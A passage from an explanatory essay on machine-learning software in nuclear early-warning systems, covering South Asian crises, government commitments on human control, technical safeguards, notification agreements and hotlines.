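or just over six minutes. In Blair's American timeline, the president's briefing does not begin until the ninth minute. Even perfect software could not make tactical warning very useful here, so strategic warning has to do most of the work. This makes a false report of preparations more dangerous than it would be between Washington and Moscow, and a reliable report that nothing is happening more valuable.

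Storing warheads apart from launchers offers some protection against false alarms. SIPRI lists India among the states that typically do this in peacetime, so a six-minute false alarm would probably be over before India could respond to it. But the other side will then look for signs that India is joining warheads to missiles. India's newer missiles also come in sealed canisters, so some may already have warheads attached.

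Something close to the Arland chain has happened in the region without any AI. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Pakistan kept its reserves in the field after its own exercises and moved some to where they could threaten Indian Punjab. India then rushed troops to the border. Each government could call its own steps defensive, and they pulled back only after talks in early 1987.

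Observation had the opposite effect in 1990, when India and Pakistan each again feared an attack during a crisis over Kashmir. American military attachés toured the border areas and found that neither army had made the preparations needed for an offensive. American diplomats shared the attachés' reports with both governments and later said the reports had helped calm the crisis. The attachés were outsiders, both sides had agreed to their visits, and their findings did not help anyone target missiles. A satellite program run by one of the rivals would lack these advantages.

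In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 120 km into Pakistan in under four minutes. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and Pakistan did not fire back. It was a single missile on an otherwise quiet day. If software had flagged launchers leaving India's garrisons that morning, Pakistani officers would have found it much harder to dismiss the missile as an accident.

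## Safeguards and government commitments

Most government commitments on AI and nuclear weapons apply to the decision to use a weapon. By that point, a leader may already have received a false warning and forces may have gone on higher alert.

### Promises of human control

In a 2022 working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* traces what happened to this wording. The United States put it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before the launch that November, after talks with allies suggested that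 the subject needed more discussion. The wording returned in a 2024 document from REAIM, an international summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, including Pakistan and the three states that wrote the 2022 paper. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

| Date | Who made the commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
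| 2024 | More than 60 states at REAIM | The same |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "Human control and oversight", in a text on nuclear command, control and communications |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, by an American account | The launch of major military operations |

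The US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order on nuclear use requires positive human action. This principle applies after a president has decided.

The General Assembly passed its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from Singapore's RSIS, reports that all nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against wording close to their own, though they may have disliked other parts of the text. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's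 *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls disarmament and the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

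The 2022 NPT conference ended without an agreed final document, so the treaty's members as a whole never adopted the commitment in the three countries' paper. A preparatory meeting in spring 2025 also ended without agreed recommendations.

The newest and vaguest commitment is between the US and China. After a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

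A false warning could cause a crisis without breaking any of these promises. If a classifier counts 40 lorries as missile launchers, an analyst passes on the count, and a president raises the alert status, people have still made every decision and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. The words "informing" and "oversight" come closest to covering the classifier, but an analyst who glances at its output and clicks "accept" arguably counts as human involvement. The experiments on automation bias show that this kind of involvement could achieve little.

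In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. States also define nuclear command, control and communications differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes awareness of events around the world. The two countries could therefore sign the same commitment and disagree about whether it covers satellite warning.

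### Technical safeguards

Keeping sensor channels independent guards against one software error producing two apparent confirmations. At a minimum, the satellite and the radar should not share a classifier or its training data. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data.

Developing systems separately protects against shared errors less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than independent errors would explain, partly because the same inputs were hard for everyone. Learned classifiers could also fail on the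 same inputs. Keeping one channel free of learned software would be safer and would also meet Higgins's requirement that the system still work if the AI fails. The direct sensor displays that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were such a channel, and their success is probably the best evidence for any technical safeguard.

Calibrated confidence scores are meant to stop officers from giving a report more weight than it deserves. Engineers collect past reports that the software scored at about 90%, for example, and count how many were right. If only 70% were, they correct the scores. This is hardest for the highest scores, which matter most in a warning. Suppose reports scored at 99% are right only 97% of the time, which means three times as many errors as the score implies. A test on 100 such reports would still have a 19% chance of showing no more than the one error that the score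 implies.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, which changes in a crisis. Software could report a likelihood ratio instead of a probability, such as "this image is 20 times likelier if a launcher is present than if one is not". Officers would then combine the ratio with what they know about the situation, and they would need training to do that well.

Software that can decline to classify addresses errors on unfamiliar objects. In the standard rule, it should decline whenever

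chance of a wrong label > cost of asking a person / cost of a wrong label

If a wrong label is 50 times as bad as asking an analyst, the software should decline to label a vehicle when the chance of error is above 2%. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 vehicles, 950 are familiar types with a 1% error rate and 50 are unfamiliar types with a 40% error rate. Labelling them all would produce about 30 errors. If the software declines to label 50 of the familiar vehicles and 40 of the unfamiliar ones, it makes 13 errors and analysts have 90 vehicles to check.

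The rule works only if unfamiliar objects get low scores, but neural networks can give high scores to wrong answers. When war changes how everything looks, the software may also decline most of its cases and overload analysts when they are already busiest.

Tests on rare and altered data can reveal distribution shift and weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. For a missile-warning filter, engineers could remove every launch of one missile type from the training data, retrain the filter, and count how many of those launches it discards. Repeating this for each type would give some idea of whether the filter would discard launches of a new missile, which a test on a random mix of past launches cannot show. A separate team should also try to fool the software. SIPRI found that, apart from the 2024 REAIM document, most international initiatives on military AI contain little about such attacks.

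Logs help engineers find the cause of a false alarm and measure how often such errors happen, though they cannot prevent the first one. A useful log would store the raw sensor data, the software version, the threshold, the score and the operator's decision. Engineers could then rerun old cases on each new version and see which results had changed. Under the American declaration of 2023, the relevant military personnel should be able to audit AI data sources.

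No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a rule requiring all these measures in its nuclear warning software. The Pentagon's request for fused alerts comes closest.

### Software that argues against an alarm

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that a warning is false. He argued that AI could only slightly speed up warning systems, which already process sensor data quickly. He credited people such as Petrov and Perroots with preventing disaster by doubting the apparent threat. His algorithm would train on past false alerts and test each new alert against them, so that leaders would have more information than the sensors' conclusion alone.

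Sankaran does not give a detailed design, but a simple version could run through known innocent causes.

| Check | Past alarm it might have exposed |
|---|---|
| Are the sun, clouds and satellite positioned to produce a reflection? | September 1983 |
| Has anyone announced a launch from this place? | January 1995 |
| Does the track match an object about to fall from orbit? | October 1979 |
| Is anyone running test software on the network? | November 1979 |
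| Do the sensors' own data match the command posts' screens? | June 1980 |

These checks look good partly because they are based on hindsight, and ordinary programs could do all of them. A trained algorithm would learn from thousands of routine false tracks but only a handful of serious false alarms, each with a different cause, so it would probably be best at recognising the alarms that officers already dismiss easily.

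A program could check alarms from the hypothetical satellite in the section on probability theory. If it labeled 80% of false alarms "probably false" but also gave that label to 5% of real attacks, the label would divide the odds of an attack by 16. In calm times, the chance that an alarm with this label is real would fall from 1% to about 0.06%. In the severe crisis, it would fall from 91% to 38%, which is still too high to reassure a president.

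If the program finds no innocent explanation for an alarm in the crisis, the chance of attack rises from 91% to 98%. A false alarm with a new cause that the program cannot explain would therefore become more convincing.

Nobody can directly test whether the error rate is below 5%. By the rule of three, that would take about 60 real attacks, all correctly left unlabelled. Instead, engineers would have to use missile tests and launches in other countries' wars, which may not resemble a surprise attack. An attacker who knew about the checks could also try to pass them, for example by announcing a test launch first.

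Israeli intelligence made this mistake without software before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. It saw Egypt's military build-up but largely accepted that it was an exercise. Israel later set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment, whether it was alarming or reassuring. That seems a better model than a program that only generates arguments for calm.

Such a program should not be able to delete or delay an alarm. It could show a possible cause of the alarm and the evidence that would confirm it, such as a bright spot staying over the same clouds when a missile would have moved. It would be more useful for strategic warning, where analysts have hours to check a holiday calendar or the local news. But a language model can invent an innocent explanation for almost any movement, so analysts would need evidence that a real mobilisation would be unlikely to produce.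 No test of such a program on nuclear warnings appears to be public.

### Independent reviews and limits on alerts

A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It addresses failures that nobody inside the system notices, often because each office knows only its own part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

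A review team could list every place where machine-learning software affects a warning and find out who can change the software's threshold. It could then simulate a fault like the one in June 1980 and see how far the false report spreads.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one such review for the United States in the early 1990s, and the Navy later added a coded lock to the launch system on its missile submarines. This is evidence that a review can change equipment, though the lock prevents unauthorised launches and does not reduce false alarms. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress ordered another review, which was to cover the warning system as well as the weapons.

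Limits on raising alert status from a machine report alone are meant to keep a software error from causing military movements that the other side can see. Under such a rule, officers could respond to a machine report by calling in analysts or ordering another image. Before they moved launchers or bombers, a person would have to examine the original data and find support from a separate source. The rule could also make any precaution expire after a few hours unless officials renewed it, so that an alert did not outlast the evidence for it.

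The United States made a related change after the June 1980 alarms by withdrawing Strategic Air Command's instruction to alert bombers on any indication of an attack. No government appears to have published a similar rule for AI. The objection to such a rule is that bombers on the ground are easy targets, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive before a second source confirmed the attack. This objection is much weaker for reports of troop movements, because there is usually time to look again.

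### Notice of exercises and launches

Notification agreements require governments to share some of their plans in advance so that other governments don't mistake an exercise or a test launch for an attack.

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches from land or submarines, including the launch and impact areas. A 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of certain major exercises with heavy bombers. When Moscow suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving launch notices. India and Pakistan have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the one India fired by accident in 2022.

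The number of false alarms these notices have prevented is hard to measure, because prevented alarms leave no record. A notice can also fail to reach the radar crew, as happened in 1995. A cheap improvement would be for warning software to read notices automatically and display them beside a matching track.

Notice of troop exercises is easier to abuse. The Vienna Document, a set of European rules, requires 42 days' notice of large exercises, except those called without warning to the troops involved. It also lets a country ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine did so during the Russian build-up of April 2021, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Ukraine learned something from the refusal, but not enough to tell whether an attack was coming.

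### Hotlines

A hotline lets a government ask about a suspicious movement or explain its own. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft carriers sent planes towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. This is probably the clearest case of a government using a hotline to explain a movement that the other side might have misread, though nobody can know how Moscow would have reacted without the message.

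In 1971 the two governments went further and agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not guarantee that they will do so. Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the false alarm of November 1979, which suggests that Washington had not already given him a satisfactory explanation. A government can also refuse a call, as China did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

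The newest proposal is a US-China channel for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and left the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments agreed to the channel within a week. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

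EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, an expert it cites, warns that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. The governments have agreed to the channel, but there is no public record of its use.

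The channel would suit some failures better than others. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could report this before Beijing took it for an attack. But if American software mistook a Chinese exercise for preparations for war, Washington would not know it had an incident to report. Officials would have to use the channel to ask what China was doing, which would reveal something about what American satellites had seen. The military memorandum may be more relevant to that case, depending on what it contains.

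### Objections to the safeguards

Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because an opponent who knew a government's detection threshold could try to keep its forces just below it. But a government can publish its rules for raising an alert without revealing thresholds, and independent reviewers with security clearance can examine the rest. Some openness may also help in a crisis. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on internet governance, who worries that opaque AI in nuclear systems will make leaders doubt those systems in an emergency.

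Verification is harder, because an update can change software overnight. SIPRI points out that inspectors have mostly relied on physical evidence, which is poorly suited to checking compliance with rules about AI, and that the NPT limits what nuclear-armed states can share with others. It suggests learning from civilian nuclear safety, where countries use common standards and review each other's work. But many of the safeguards don't need verification. A government that keeps its radar and satellite software separate protects itself from its own false alarms, whatever its rivals do. The other side can also partly check launch notices by using its satellites to confirm that a launch matches the notice.

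Some safeguards would slow the response. A 30-second check would use a sixth of the three minutes officers have in Blair's timeline if they had to stop work while it ran. Automatic checks can run while officers study the track, which removes most of the delay. Asking another government for an explanation takes much longer and is realistic mainly for strategic warning.

Policies that give leaders more time are meant to ease the pressure to act before anyone has checked a warning. The 2022 working paper also included a commitment to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, but set no minimum. Higgins argues that governments should use AI to gain time for decisions, not to rush them. They would have to choose this deliberately, because a military could instead use three minutes saved by faster software to prepare an earlier launch. In 2013 President Barack Obama told the Pentagon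 to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack. The evidence that more time reduces the risk comes mainly from models such as the one by Barrett and colleagues.

A government that fears a disarming strike may reject these measures, because it could lose the weapons it needs for retaliation while it waits. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind in AI could also push states towards launch on warning. The objection to waiting is fairly easy to answer for countries with submarines safely at sea, but harder for a country with a few land-based missiles. Such a country could still adopt independent sensor channels, better tests and launch notices, since none of these requires it to wait for a warhead to land. It would probably want better-protected missiles before it agreed to delay a launch.
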